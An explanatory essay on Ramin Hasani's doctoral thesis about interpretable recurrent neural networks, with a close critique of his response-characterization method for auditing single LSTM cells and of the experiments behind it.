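# Ramin Hasani's doctoral thesis on interpretable recurrent networks and his method for auditing LSTM cells

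## The thesis and what it means by interpretability

*Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* is the doctoral thesis of Ramin Hasani, a computer scientist who later became chief executive of the company Liquid AI. He wrote it at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, and dated it 10 April 2020. The thesis is about recurrent neural networks, AI programs that read a stream of data one step at a time and keep a memory of what came before. Engineers use these networks to control robots and vehicles, where a wrong output can injure someone. Hasani asks how people can understand why such a network acts as it does.

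Radu Grosu of TU Wien advised the thesis, and Daniela Rus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the second advisor. Dieter Haerle, whom Hasani thanks as his supervisor at the chipmaker Infineon, was the industry advisor. Nando de Freitas of Google DeepMind and Sriram Sankaranarayanan of the University of Colorado Boulder were the external reviewers.

Most of the chapters are based on joint papers. Mathias Lechner, a researcher at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, co-wrote at least one paper behind each of Chapters 2 to 7, and Hasani writes that the dissertation would not have been possible without him. Two of the papers were still under revision in April 2020. The one behind Chapter 3, by Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, came out later as *Liquid Time-Constant Networks*. Chapter 7, which contains the method for auditing trained networks, reprints a 2019 conference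 paper on which Hasani and Alexander Amini share first authorship. The experiments are therefore a group's work, and Hasani ties them together in the introduction, which includes his definition of interpretability.

### Recurrent networks, LSTM cells and continuous time

A recurrent neural network (RNN) holds its memory in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At step t it combines the new input Iₜ with the previous hidden state xₜ₋₁ and produces an output yₜ:

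xₜ = f(W·xₜ₋₁ + V·Iₜ + b)

yₜ = g(C·xₜ + d)

Here W, V and C are tables of weights, b and d are constants, and f and g are fixed nonlinear functions. Training sets the weights and constants. After that, only the hidden state changes from step to step. Since xₜ depends on xₜ₋₁, which depends on xₜ₋₂ and so on, an early input can still affect the current output.

That chain also makes training difficult. The training algorithm unrolls the network into a long row of steps and passes the error signal backwards through them, multiplying it by another factor at each step. If the factors are small, the signal shrinks towards zero and the network fails to learn links between distant events. If they are large, the signal grows too large and training becomes unstable.

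Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997 to get around this. An LSTM cell, one unit of such a network, keeps a stored value c apart from its output y. Three gates, each a number between 0 and 1, regulate the traffic: i lets new material in, f sets how much of the old value stays, and o sets how much the cell passes on. With v standing for the signals from the layer below together with the layer's own previous outputs, the cell computes

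z = tanh(Wᶻ·v), i = σ(Wⁱ·v), f = σ(Wᶠ·v), o = σ(Wᵒ·v)

cₜ = i·z + f·cₜ₋₁

yₜ = o·tanh(cₜ)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and tanh into −1 to 1. Suppose a cell has stored 0.8, the new material z is −0.5, and the gates are i = 0.1, f = 0.9 and o = 0.5. The new stored value is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.67, and the output is 0.5 × tanh(0.67), or about 0.29. The old value carries over by addition, which helps the network retain events over long stretches. But this design also makes the unit more complicated, because its output can be near zero while the stored value is large, and all three gates change with every input.

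Both of these networks advance in ticks. A continuous-time RNN works differently: its equations give the speed at which each neuron's state is changing at any instant. Hasani takes the standard form from Funahashi and Nakamura's work of 1993:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ/τᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·σ(Aᵢⱼ·xⱼ + Bᵢ)

The sum is the combined signal that neuron i receives from the others. The term −xᵢ/τᵢ pulls the neuron's state back towards zero at a rate set by the time constant τᵢ. Without any signal from the others, the state decays as e^(−t/τ), so a neuron with a time constant of a tenth of a second keeps about 37% of its state after a tenth of a second, while one with a time constant of a second takes a full second to decay that far. The time constant is fixed in the standard form but varies with the input in Hasani's own liquid time-constant networks.

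This form suits robots because cars and robot arms move continuously, and differential equations are the usual way to describe such movement. Funahashi and Nakamura proved that a continuous-time RNN with enough neurons can approximate the trajectories of a smooth dynamical system to any desired accuracy over a finite period, though their proof covers only networks with fixed time constants and no outside input. Hasani adds that these networks can handle measurements that arrive at irregular intervals, need fewer parameters, and let the engineer choose how finely to compute the solution.

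A controller must also be stable, because it runs in a loop, with its steering changing the next camera image, and may run far longer than any sequence it was trained on. Hasani and his colleagues trained their recurrent driving networks on stretches of 16 steps, about half a second, and had to cap the internal states of the LSTM and the standard continuous-time RNN to stop them from growing without limit on the road. According to control theory, the state of a linear continuous-time network cannot grow without limit if the eigenvalues of its governing matrix, which give the growth rates of its patterns of activity, all have negative real parts. Chapter 2 gives a training penalty that enforces this condition, although Hasani concedes that it does not prove that the whole loop of controller and surroundings is stable.

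A computer still has to solve the equations in small steps. In the driving experiments, the camera delivered 30 frames a second and the program took six solver steps per frame, or 180 updates a second. This takes a lot of computation, and in *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021) call the solvers a bottleneck that has significantly slowed the scaling of such networks. LSTMs, which update in discrete steps, can also control robots, so continuous time suits control but isn't required for it.

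### A definition made out of other goals

Hasani opens his section on interpretability by conceding that the term has no formal, mathematical definition. He offers a comparison first: one model is more interpretable than another if people can better comprehend its internal dynamics, its way of reaching decisions and its predictions. That is close to ordinary usage. For more rigour he then turns to properties that people want from machine learning systems, which he regards as well defined, and says where the thesis takes up each one:

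- causality: how changes to the network's parameters and parts alter its decisions (Chapter 3);
- fairness: decisions do not depend on chosen sensitive features, such as gender, ethnicity or the background of an image (Chapter 6);
- robustness and reliability: the network keeps working when something disturbs its inputs or parameters (Chapters 4 to 6);
- usability: the system gives users information that makes their task easier (Chapters 5 and 6);
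- trust: users have confidence in deploying the system, which stability guarantees or a better grasp of its dynamics can raise (Chapters 2 to 7).

Interpretability, he concludes, is "the method that investigates whether" a system achieves these properties. He uses "interpretability" and "auditability" interchangeably.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give nearly the same list, with privacy added, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. But they treat these properties as goals separate from interpretability, which they define as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". In their account, interpretability helps people check the other goals when nobody can write down a complete test. For example, no list of scenarios covers every way a self-driving car might fail, so people inspect the system's reasoning. The explanation serves as evidence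 about whether the system is safe or fair. Hasani's definition still involves checking such properties, but it doesn't require an explanation.

A drawback of his wording is that adding noise to a car's camera images and counting the crashes qualifies as an interpretability method, because it investigates robustness, even if nobody learns anything about how the network works. The thesis itself describes a network that is robust in a way its designers do not understand. In Chapter 6, maps of the pixels that most influenced a small driving network suggest that it kept its attention on the road's horizon when noise corrupted the images. Hasani writes in the closing chapter that the mechanism behind this is "still an open question".

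A system can also be interpretable without being reliable. Anyone can understand a rule that brakes whenever a sensor reports an obstacle within five metres, but it fails when mud covers the sensor. People can also trust a system without understanding it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system that needs no explanation, because people have studied the problem and validated the solutions well enough to rely on them.

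A few pages later, Hasani sets out to approach interpretability by designing networks that satisfy many of these properties. Interpretability was earlier a way to check for the properties, but now a network becomes interpretable by having them. Fairness is missing from this second list, and the chapter meant to deal with it reports network size, crashes, smoothness of neural activity and attention under noise, none of which compares decisions across sensitive groups. Calling a network fair with respect to image backgrounds because it ignores the roadside would stretch the word a long way.

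Hasani's choice has some merit, because engineers can quantify robustness far more easily than comprehension. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a review of the field, reports no agreement on a definition of interpretability and finds that Doshi-Velez and Kim's "clearly lacks mathematical rigour". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that many papers call their models interpretable without further explanation. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) makes the same complaint and adds that researchers fail to ask what purpose interpretability serves, whereas Hasani at least states his purposes.

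Yet Hasani gains precision about properties other than interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that where researchers have formalised fairness or privacy, they have made progress without needing interpretability. The need arises where formal criteria are lacking. Lipton similarly writes, in a passage that *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) quotes, that people want interpretations to serve goals they "struggle to model formally". So the better defined a property on Hasani's list is, the less it requires an interpretable network. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, keeps these properties apart. It places robustness and reliability close to the trustworthiness of an interpretation method, treats fairness as a constraint on models, and considers separately whether people can understand the result.

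*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) lists two definitions narrower than Hasani's: how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, and how consistently a person can predict what the model will decide. The second could be tested directly by showing people a driving network's internal state and asking them to predict its next steering command. Hasani's definition does not require such a test. In a later paper, *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues, including Hasani, still see a need for a "formal and quantitative understanding" of what makes robot learning interpretable. When the thesis describes a network as interpretable, it therefore helps to check which property the experiment measured.

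### Five obstacles and two routes

Hasani gives five reasons why people find RNNs hard to interpret. The first is the size of the network. As it grows, the contribution of any single neuron becomes hard to identify and often irrelevant. He cites Frankle and Carbin's finding that small sub-networks of a large network, trained alone, can perform about as well as the whole, and infers that knowledge is more likely stored in groups of neurons than in single ones. The second is the size of the input. The driving networks in the thesis take colour images of 200 by 78 pixels, or 46,800 numbers per frame, and tracing the effect of each number is infeasible. The third is that the parameters are so entangled with these inputs that nobody can state what each contributes to a decision. The fourth is that the network combines inputs and parameters nonlinearly, so even a single decision is hard to explain.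 The fifth is the feedback loop, which makes the present state depend on all earlier ones.

Only the feedback loop is specific to recurrent networks; the rest applies to deep learning in general. The argument about size also creates a problem for Hasani's audit in Chapter 7, which examines cells one at a time. If knowledge sits in groups of neurons, single cells may be the wrong unit to examine.

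Hasani addresses these obstacles in two ways. In Chapters 3 to 6 he designs networks that people can follow from the start, including the small driving network, and in Chapter 7 he interprets LSTMs that have already been trained. He also places Chapter 8, on modelling analogue circuits, in the second group, though it describes building an interpretable network. The division resembles Lipton's distinction between transparency to humans and explanation after the fact, except that Lipton treats them as competing notions of interpretability and Hasani pursues both under one definition.

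The thesis also sorts interpretation methods by the role people play in them. Some rely on a human expert, such as a doctor, which Hasani considers too laborious for large networks. Others replace the expert with a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for understanding. His audit is of this second kind. It feeds a standard signal into an isolated LSTM cell and measures the response. Proxies scale well, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once other evidence, such as experiments with people, has shown that the kind of model in question is easier to understand.

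## How the method tests a single LSTM cell

Hasani, Amini, Lechner, Felix Naser, Grosu and Rus described the audit in *Response characterization for auditing cell dynamics in long short-term memory networks*. They posted the paper online in September 2018 and presented it at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) in Budapest in July 2019.

When Hasani and colleagues wrote their paper, most people who wanted to know what an RNN had learned trained it on text and looked at pictures of its hidden state. Some cells tracked features of grammar or meaning, but a researcher can recognise such a cell only by knowing the language. Anyone who can read the text will notice if a cell's value jumps at every opening bracket, but a jump at the 212th reading of a carbon dioxide record has no obvious meaning. Hasani's team therefore expected these techniques to work poorly on other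 time series. Attention mechanisms, which force a network to concentrate on part of its input, also gave some insight, but they require changing the network's design. The team wanted a test that works on any trained LSTM, whatever its data.

### Observability

The method begins with observability, a concept from control theory. A system is observable if, for any two different starting states, some sequence of inputs makes it produce different outputs. Suppose a network has two neurons and outputs only their sum. The states (0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.4) both give 0.5. If each neuron just adds its input to its old value, the two sums stay equal whatever the input. But if each neuron also applies tanh to its total, and an input of 1 enters the first neuron with weight 1 and the second with weight 2, the next sums are 1.81 and 1.78, so the output distinguishes the two starting states.

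Albertini and Sontag (1992) settled the question for plain recurrent networks in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They write the network as

x⁺ = σ(A·x + B·u), y = C·x

where x⁺ is the next state, u the input, and A, B and C the recurrent, input and output weights. They assume a suitable nonlinear σ, such as the logistic function. They also assume that every neuron receives some input and that no two neurons have equal or exactly opposite input weights. Such a network is observable if and only if it meets two conditions:

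- no difference between two states disappears both from the output and from the sum A·x that determines the next state;
- no group of neurons lacks output weights and feeds only its own members, since its activity would then never reach the output.

An engineer can check both with matrix algebra. An LSTM doesn't fit the equation, because its gates multiply the stored value by numbers that change with the input and the previous outputs. Hasani and colleagues found the resulting dynamics too hard to write in a form that would let them verify observability, so they fed signals into the cells and measured the outputs.

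The method probably did not need observability. Hasani calls it the first necessary condition for interpreting a dynamical system analytically, and says that observable systems have unique parameter settings, which one can then reason about. But Albertini and Sontag use observability to mean that states can be told apart when the weights are known. They treat recovering the weights from inputs and outputs as a different problem, which they had addressed in earlier work. The auditor of a trained LSTM faces neither problem, because the weights are stored in a file and a program can print the hidden state at every step.

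Mathematical analysis of LSTMs also turned out to be possible on some neighbouring questions. In *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019) proved that the influence of an LSTM's starting state fades, and that its state stays bounded, if

f̄ + ō·ī·‖U‖ < 1

Here f̄, ō and ī are upper bounds on the forget, output and input gates, and ‖U‖ measures the strength of the recurrent weights that feed the new material. If the bounds are 0.8, 1 and 0.5, ‖U‖ must be below 0.4. A stricter condition guarantees that two copies of the network that start in different states converge when given the same inputs, so an engineer can find the network's state by running a copy.

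*Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, converged to dynamics of this kind without any such constraint when trained on a mobile-robot task. These results establish whether a whole network is well behaved, but not what any single cell contributes, which the audit is meant to identify.

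### The test procedure

Response characterization is a standard technique in signal processing, and Hasani cites a 1983 textbook, *Signals and Systems*, for it. To learn how an unknown circuit behaves, an engineer applies a simple known signal and records the result. The audit does the same with each cell:

1. Take a trained network of M LSTM cells. Note the number of input and output channels in its training data, the main frequencies and the range of amplitudes, and design the test signals accordingly.
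2. Extract the input and recurrent weights of one cell and build a small system that contains only that cell.
3. Feed it a step, a signal that is 0 until time T/2 and 1 afterwards, and record the output yₜ.
4. Feed it a sinusoid, xₜ = sin(2πft), and record the output again.
5. Compute five metrics from the two recordings.
6. Repeat for all M cells, rank the cells by each metric, and plot the distribution of each metric across the network.

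Testing a network of 128 cells takes 256 short simulations and no retraining. The authors released their code as *Response charactrization for interpretation of the dynamics of long short term memory*. The code includes a plain LSTM cell and a script that plots the cell's internal state and gate values during a test, so a user can also see why a cell responded as it did.

The first half of the step signal gives the cell time to settle, which depends mainly on the forget gate. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, show that a cell retains information for roughly T steps if its forget gate is near 1 − 1/T and its input gate near 1/T. A forget gate of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. If the auditor holds each level of the signal for only 50 steps, the cell has not settled when the step arrives, and neither its starting value nor its final value is a resting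 value.

### The five metrics

The step gives two of the metrics. The **delta response** is the change in output between the resting value before the step and the steady value after it:

Δ = y_final − y_initial

The authors call this the "relative difference" of the two, but subtraction is the sensible reading, since dividing by the initial output would fail for any cell that rests at zero. They take the size of Δ as the cell's strength and expect the strongest cells to contribute most to the network's decision. They call cells with a positive response excitatory and those with a negative response inhibitory.

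**Settling time** is the time from the step until the output comes within a 90% window of its final value. Counted in steps n after the change, it is

t_s = the smallest n for which |yₙ − y_final| ≤ 0.1·|y_final|

The authors use settling time to separate fast cells from slow ones and to predict which cells will be active at which phase of an input sequence. The formula follows the paper's wording literally and suits cells that start near zero. But a cell that rests at 0.50 and moves to 0.55 is within 10% of its final value when the step arrives, so its settling time is zero however slowly it moves. Measuring 90% of the change, rather than 90% of the final value, would avoid this.

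The sinusoid gives the other three. **Sine amplitude** is the difference between the highest and lowest output:

A = max(yₜ) − min(yₜ)

Like the delta response, the response to an oscillating input is used to rank cells by their contribution. Hasani and his coauthors consider it especially useful for networks trained on cyclic data. A cell can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a very slow cell may respond strongly to a lasting step but barely move during a fast oscillation, because the input reverses before the cell has accumulated much.

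The **dominant output frequency** is the frequency at which the output has the most power:

f̂ = argmax S_yy(f)

S_yy, the power spectral density, gives the strength of each frequency in the output. A change of frequency between input and output shows that the cell is nonlinear. For example, a cell that responds alike to positive and negative inputs peaks twice in every input cycle, so its output has double the frequency of its input. Hasani and colleagues instead read a change of frequency as a sign that the cell shifts the phase of its input, which seems mistaken because a pure delay doesn't change the frequency.

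For phase, the better guide is the **correlation** between input and output:

Σₜ (xₜ − E[x])·(yₜ − E[y])

E[x] and E[y] are the averages of the two signals. The sum is positive when input and output rise together and negative when the output falls as the input rises. Unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, the sum is not divided by the spread of the signals, so it depends on both the size and the timing of the output. If the output is a sine wave of height a (measured from its midline) that lags the input by an angle φ, the sum over complete cycles is proportional to a·cos φ. A cell with height 0.9 and a lag of 80 degrees therefore gets about the same sum as a cell with height 0.16 and no lag. An excitatory cell whose output lags by more than a quarter of a cycle gets a negative sum and looks inhibitory.

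### A worked example

A simplified cell shows how the step metrics behave. This is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Freeze the input gate at 0.5 and the output gate at 1, and let the stored value start at zero. At the step, the candidate value z, the new material offered to the memory, jumps from 0 to 0.762, which is tanh(1). Each step then adds 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.381 to whatever the forget gate has kept:

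cₜ = 0.381 + f·cₜ₋₁, yₜ = tanh(cₜ)

The stored value stops changing when the amount lost equals the amount added, at c = 0.381/(1 − f). That is 1.90 for a forget gate of 0.8 and 0.76 for a forget gate of 0.5. The outputs are:

| Steps after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate 0.8 | 0.363 | 0.595 | 0.730 | 0.809 | 0.857 | 0.886 | 0.957 |
| Forget gate 0.5 | 0.363 | 0.516 | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.642 |

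With a forget gate of 0.8, the output settles at about 0.96. The fifth output is just below 90 per cent of that value (0.861) and the sixth is above it, so the settling time is 6 steps. With a forget gate of 0.5, the output settles at about 0.64 and the settling time is 3 steps. Tallec and Ollivier's rule gives memories of about 5 and 2 steps for these forget gates, the same order of magnitude as the settling times.

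Both cells start from zero, so their delta responses are 0.96 and 0.64. They receive the same input through identical input gates and differ only in their forget gates. That difference raises both the delta response and the settling time, so an auditor who finds that slow cells also tend to have large delta responses may be seeing two effects of the same cause.

The settling time also depends on the size of the test signal. If the candidate value jumps to 0.381 instead of 0.762, the cell with forget gate 0.8 settles at 0.74 and takes 9 steps instead of 6. The larger input drives the output close to tanh's ceiling of 1, where further growth in the stored value barely changes the output. The stored value itself needs 11 steps to reach 90% of its final level in both cases.

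A linear system has no such ceiling. Its response to a single step determines its response to any other input, so engineers can learn a lot from one test. This isn't true of an LSTM cell, especially when its gates can change with the input. The authors acknowledge that an LSTM's dynamics "cannot be fully captured by fundamental input sequences". Their metrics describe how a cell reacts to two particular signals, so it matters that those signals resemble the data in amplitude and frequency.

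### What isolation leaves out

In the full network, each cell computes its three gates and its candidate value from four weighted sums, each of which includes the previous outputs of all the cells in the layer. In a layer of 128 cells, each cell therefore has 128 recurrent weights per sum, or 512 in all. A cell on its own receives no outputs from other cells, so at most four of those weights, the ones applied to its own previous output, still carry a signal.

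The missing signals can change a cell's speed. A gate whose sum is zero has a value of exactly 0.5. If the other cells together add 1.39 to the forget gate's sum, its value rises to 0.8. In the worked example, this increases the settling time from 3 steps to 6, so the same cell could count as fast in isolation and slow in the working network.

Cells can also hold a memory together that neither holds alone. Suppose two simple units each keep half of their value from one step to the next and pass 45% of it to the other. Tested separately, each loses half its value per step. When they are connected and start from equal values, each loses only 5% per step and takes about 14 steps to fall to half. The audit would classify both units as fast and miss the slow memory they form together. Hasani himself thinks knowledge probably sits in groups of neurons, which makes this more than a remote possibility.

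Isolating the cell lets the auditor know exactly what went into it, repeat the test, and use the test on networks trained on quite different data. Hasani and colleagues claim only to approximate "sub-regions" of a cell's dynamics, which may be enough to find cells that deserve a closer look.

Ranking cells by importance is harder, because testing a cell in isolation also ignores its output weight. In the equations of Terzi and colleagues, the network's final answer is y = C·ξ plus a constant, where ξ is the list of all the cells' outputs and C holds the weights that multiply them. If the stronger cell from the worked example has an output weight of 0.05 and the weaker one has a weight of 1, the first changes the network's answer by 0.05 and the second by 0.64, although the delta response ranks the first higher. An auditor could easily correct for this by multiplying each delta response by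 the cell's output weight. That would still miss the cell's influence through other cells, which appears only when someone switches the cell off inside the running network, as Hasani and his colleagues did to check their rankings.

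## What the experiments found and how far they support the claims

Hasani and colleagues tested the audit on LSTMs with 32 to 320 cells, trained on two classification tasks and two forecasting tasks. In sequential MNIST, the network reads a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit as a sequence of 784 brightness values and identifies the digit. In the other classification task, it classifies a protein's secondary structure, the local folds in its chain of amino acids. The forecasting tasks were to predict the S&P 500 share index and the carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii.

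### Response profiles of the trained networks

The main comparison uses a 128-cell network for each dataset. The table gives each metric's mean across the cells, followed by its spread.

| Metric | Sequential MNIST | Protein | S&P 500 | CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling time | 6.96 ± 4.08 | 7.96 ± 6.65 | 5.62 ± 1.73 | 5.65 ± 1.64 |
| Delta response | −0.04 ± 0.58 | 0.08 ± 0.54 | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
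| Sine amplitude | 0.73 ± 0.30 | 0.68 ± 0.22 | 0.31 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
| Correlation | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 2.07 ± 1.21 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| Dominant frequency | 9.83 ± 0.46 | 10.36 ± 1.65 | 2.86 ± 2.19 | 9.83 ± 0.08 |

Cells in the two classifiers respond to the sinusoid more than twice as strongly as cells in the two forecasting networks. The authors describe the protein network's cells as the fastest of the four networks, but those cells have the longest mean settling time. Their settling times also vary the most, so the network may have many fast cells and a few very slow ones that raise the mean.

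The team ranked the cells of a 64-cell MNIST network by settling time and called the first 20 fast and the last ten slow. They then plotted every cell's output in that order while the intact network read an image of a 6. The fast cells reacted almost immediately and the slow cells slightly later. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a cell's speed in isolation carries over to the working network, but it rests on one image, judged by eye. The team could have tested this link by measuring each cell's delay over a few hundred images and comparing it with the cell's settling time.

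The authors concede that simple test signals have limits. For example, if the forget gate in the earlier worked example rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the cell's memory lengthens from about 5 steps to about 100, but its settling time falls from 6 steps to 4 because the output reaches tanh's upper limit sooner. The audit would therefore rate the cell with the longer memory as faster.

The authors also sort cells into excitatory and inhibitory. The two kinds were about equally common in the 64-cell network, and about 44% of cells were excitatory in the 128-cell networks for the other three datasets. Tossing a coin for each cell would give similar results. With 128 tosses, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, so 44% is not unusual. If all three networks really had 44%, chance would be a weaker explanation, because a split that uneven over 384 tosses occurs about one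 time in fifty.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect an even split. Reversing the sign of the weights that produce a cell's candidate value also reverses the sign of the cell's stored value and output. If every weight that multiplies that output is then reversed too, the network computes the same thing as before, but an excitatory cell has become inhibitory. Training usually starts from weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, so it should produce both kinds of cell in similar numbers.

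The correlations in the table are hard to reconcile with the reported share of inhibitory cells. For the protein network, the mean is 2.07 and the spread is 1.21, so at most about a quarter of the cells can have a negative correlation, whether the spread is a variance, as the authors label it, or a standard deviation. Yet they report that 56% of the cells are inhibitory, and cite both the correlation and the delta response. The figures agree only if the table gives the mean of the correlations' absolute values.

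Almost 90% of the cells in the 64-cell network kept the dominant frequency of the input sinusoid. The authors infer from this that the cells nearly kept its phase and transformed it linearly. Neither conclusion follows, because a delay changes the phase but not the frequency, and a highly nonlinear cell can also keep the dominant frequency. For example, if a cell flattens the sinusoid into a square wave, the component at the input frequency still has nine times the power of the next strongest. A better check for linearity is to double the input and see whether the output doubles.

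### Switching cells off

Hasani and colleagues ranked the cells in each 128-cell network by delta response and again by sine amplitude. To test the rankings, they switched off one cell at a time and measured the network's error, using the misclassification rate for digits and proteins and the mean absolute error for the forecasts. They checked whether the error was larger when they switched off the cells with the strongest responses.

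In the CO₂ network, removing a cell raised the error more if the cell had a high sine amplitude or a strongly positive or strongly negative delta response. The authors report the same pattern for MNIST and say that losing a strongly responding cell reduced accuracy "dramatically".

In the stock network, most cells had similar sine amplitudes, and the damage came mainly from removing a few outliers, the cells ranked 120 to 128. The ranking by delta response was less selective, since the damaging cells were those ranked 1 to 40 and 100 to 128, or 69 of the 128. In the protein network, the smoothed error stayed constant across both rankings.

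The authors also count the protein result as a success, because they read that network's cells as responding about equally and therefore mattering equally. But the protein cells varied almost as much as the MNIST cells, with a spread of 0.54 against 0.58 for the delta response and 0.22 against 0.30 for the sine amplitude. The CO₂ cells had the smallest spreads, yet the ranking worked well there. The authors had earlier read the MNIST network's amplitudes as a sign that its cells contribute equally, which the ablation test contradicted. If similar profiles can be taken to predict either outcome, the flat protein result doesn't support the method.

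The protein network may have stored information redundantly, so that the remaining cells made up for the loss of any single cell. Or it may have done so badly on test data that it had little accuracy to lose. The paper gives no accuracy figures that would help decide between these explanations.

For the other three networks, the evidence consists of smoothed curves. The authors applied a moving average to the errors, apparently over 23 neighbouring cells at a time. A ranking of 128 cells contains fewer than six separate stretches of that length, so the curve could rise by chance. A rank correlation between response and damage would have been more informative. With 128 cells, a coefficient above about 0.17 is unlikely to arise by chance. The paper reports no coefficient and does not compare the metrics with a simpler predictor, such as the size of each cell's output weight.

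The authors also don't state what value they gave a cell's output when they switched it off, which can affect the result. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing parts of an image network at their average activity did more damage than fixing them at zero.

Ranking isolated cells saves little work in networks this small, because switching off all 128 cells in turn takes only 128 runs over the test data and measures their importance directly. The audit would be more useful for much larger networks, and Hasani and colleagues write that it scales to "large LSTM networks with millions of parameters". A layer of N cells with a single input has 4N(N + 2) parameters, because each of a cell's four weighted sums has N recurrent weights, one input weight and one constant. That gives 412,160 parameters for 320 cells, the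 largest size they tested, and a single layer would need about 500 cells to reach one million. The computation should scale well, since the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of cells. However, the ablation tests went no further than 128 cells, so they don't show whether the rankings stay accurate in larger networks.

### The effect of network size

The team then retrained the networks from scratch at different sizes. On all four datasets, sine amplitude fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cells. They explain that each cell needs to contribute less to a decision when more cells are involved. The delta responses also became more alike in larger networks.

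The 1/N rule can only be approximate. In the 128-cell MNIST network, the mean amplitude was 0.73. Under a strict 1/N rule, it would be 2.92 in a 32-cell network, but an LSTM cell's output always lies between −1 and 1, so its amplitude cannot exceed 2.

Settling time hardly changed with size, except in the protein network. The authors conclude that the networks learned the time delays in the data, whatever their size. If so, the audit could reveal something about the data as well as the network. But both trends could also arise without learning. Programs commonly start training with smaller random weights in wider layers, which weakens the response of each isolated cell, and with the forget gate at about 0.73. A weakly driven cell with that forget gate settles in 8 steps whatever the size of the network, and the means in the table range from 5.6 to 8.0. Auditing an untrained network of each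 size would have shown how much of the pattern comes from training.

In the protein networks, settling time dropped rapidly as the number of cells grew, and the correlation metric also followed a different trend from the other datasets. The authors found that the larger protein networks were heavily overfitting, meaning they memorised training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. They suggest that the extra cells specialised in pieces of the training set. An audit might therefore be able to detect overfitting without test data.

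Morcos and colleagues trained 200 image networks of identical design and then removed more and more units from each. The five that did worst on new images lost accuracy faster than the five that did best. This suggests that an overfitted protein network should also be fragile, yet removing single cells from the 128-cell version made no visible difference. That version may not have been large enough to overfit badly.

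### Single cells or groups of cells

Ranking cells one by one makes sense only if single cells have distinct functions. Morcos and colleagues tested a similar assumption in image networks without recurrence. They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image, such as one digit, and then switched that unit off. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between this preference and the resulting drop in performance was 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so units with clear preferences tended to matter less.

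This doesn't refute the audit, which ranks cells by the strength of their response, not by their preference for a class. Morcos and colleagues stress that other measures may predict importance, and they cite work in which the total size of a unit's weights did. The delta response may be closer to that kind of measure. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a unit with easily recognisable behaviour is important.

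Research on recurrent networks challenges the focus on single cells more directly. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak described a way to study the whole hidden state at once through its fixed points, states that the network leaves unchanged when it receives no input. If F is the rule that updates the hidden state h of a network with N cells, a computer can search for fixed points by minimising

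q = (1/N)·‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

q is zero at a fixed point. Near such a point, the network behaves almost linearly, and its activity can be split into patterns that each involve many cells and fade at their own rate.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied this method to LSTMs and other recurrent networks that classified reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three patterns of joint activity accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state, while in an untrained network the activity spread over many more. The team found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. Words such as "great" pushed the state towards one end, words such as "bad" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words barely moved it, so the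 state's position along the curve was a running score of how positive the review was.

The slowest pattern lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review was about 175 words long. Most other patterns faded quickly. The traces of individual cells looked impossible to interpret. An audit that isolates each cell removes the connections between cells that can sustain long-lasting patterns. It could therefore list the cells' speeds and strengths without finding how the network produces its output.

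Those networks read text, and Hasani's team wanted a method for all kinds of sequence, but similar findings exist for other data. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a 64-cell LSTM that processed the loading of a material. A few patterns again captured most of the hidden state's variation, while most single cells did not behave like the variables physicists use to describe a material's internal condition. In *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task* (2023), a second network could extract the players' level of strategic reasoning from the combined activity of 50 cells, but the researchers saw no obvious order in single cells.

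*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) also tests the group approach on a problem with a known answer. In its made-up task, "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The paper identifies patterns of decay in the trained network associated with each effect. Hasani's team could have used a similar task, with delays they chose themselves, to check whether settling times reflect delays in the data.

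Hasani and colleagues objected that methods for compressing a network's activity into a few dimensions often make it harder to audit single cells. The objection is reasonable if an engineer wants to find one faulty cell, but it is weaker if networks store knowledge mostly in groups of neurons, as Hasani himself infers in the introduction to his thesis.

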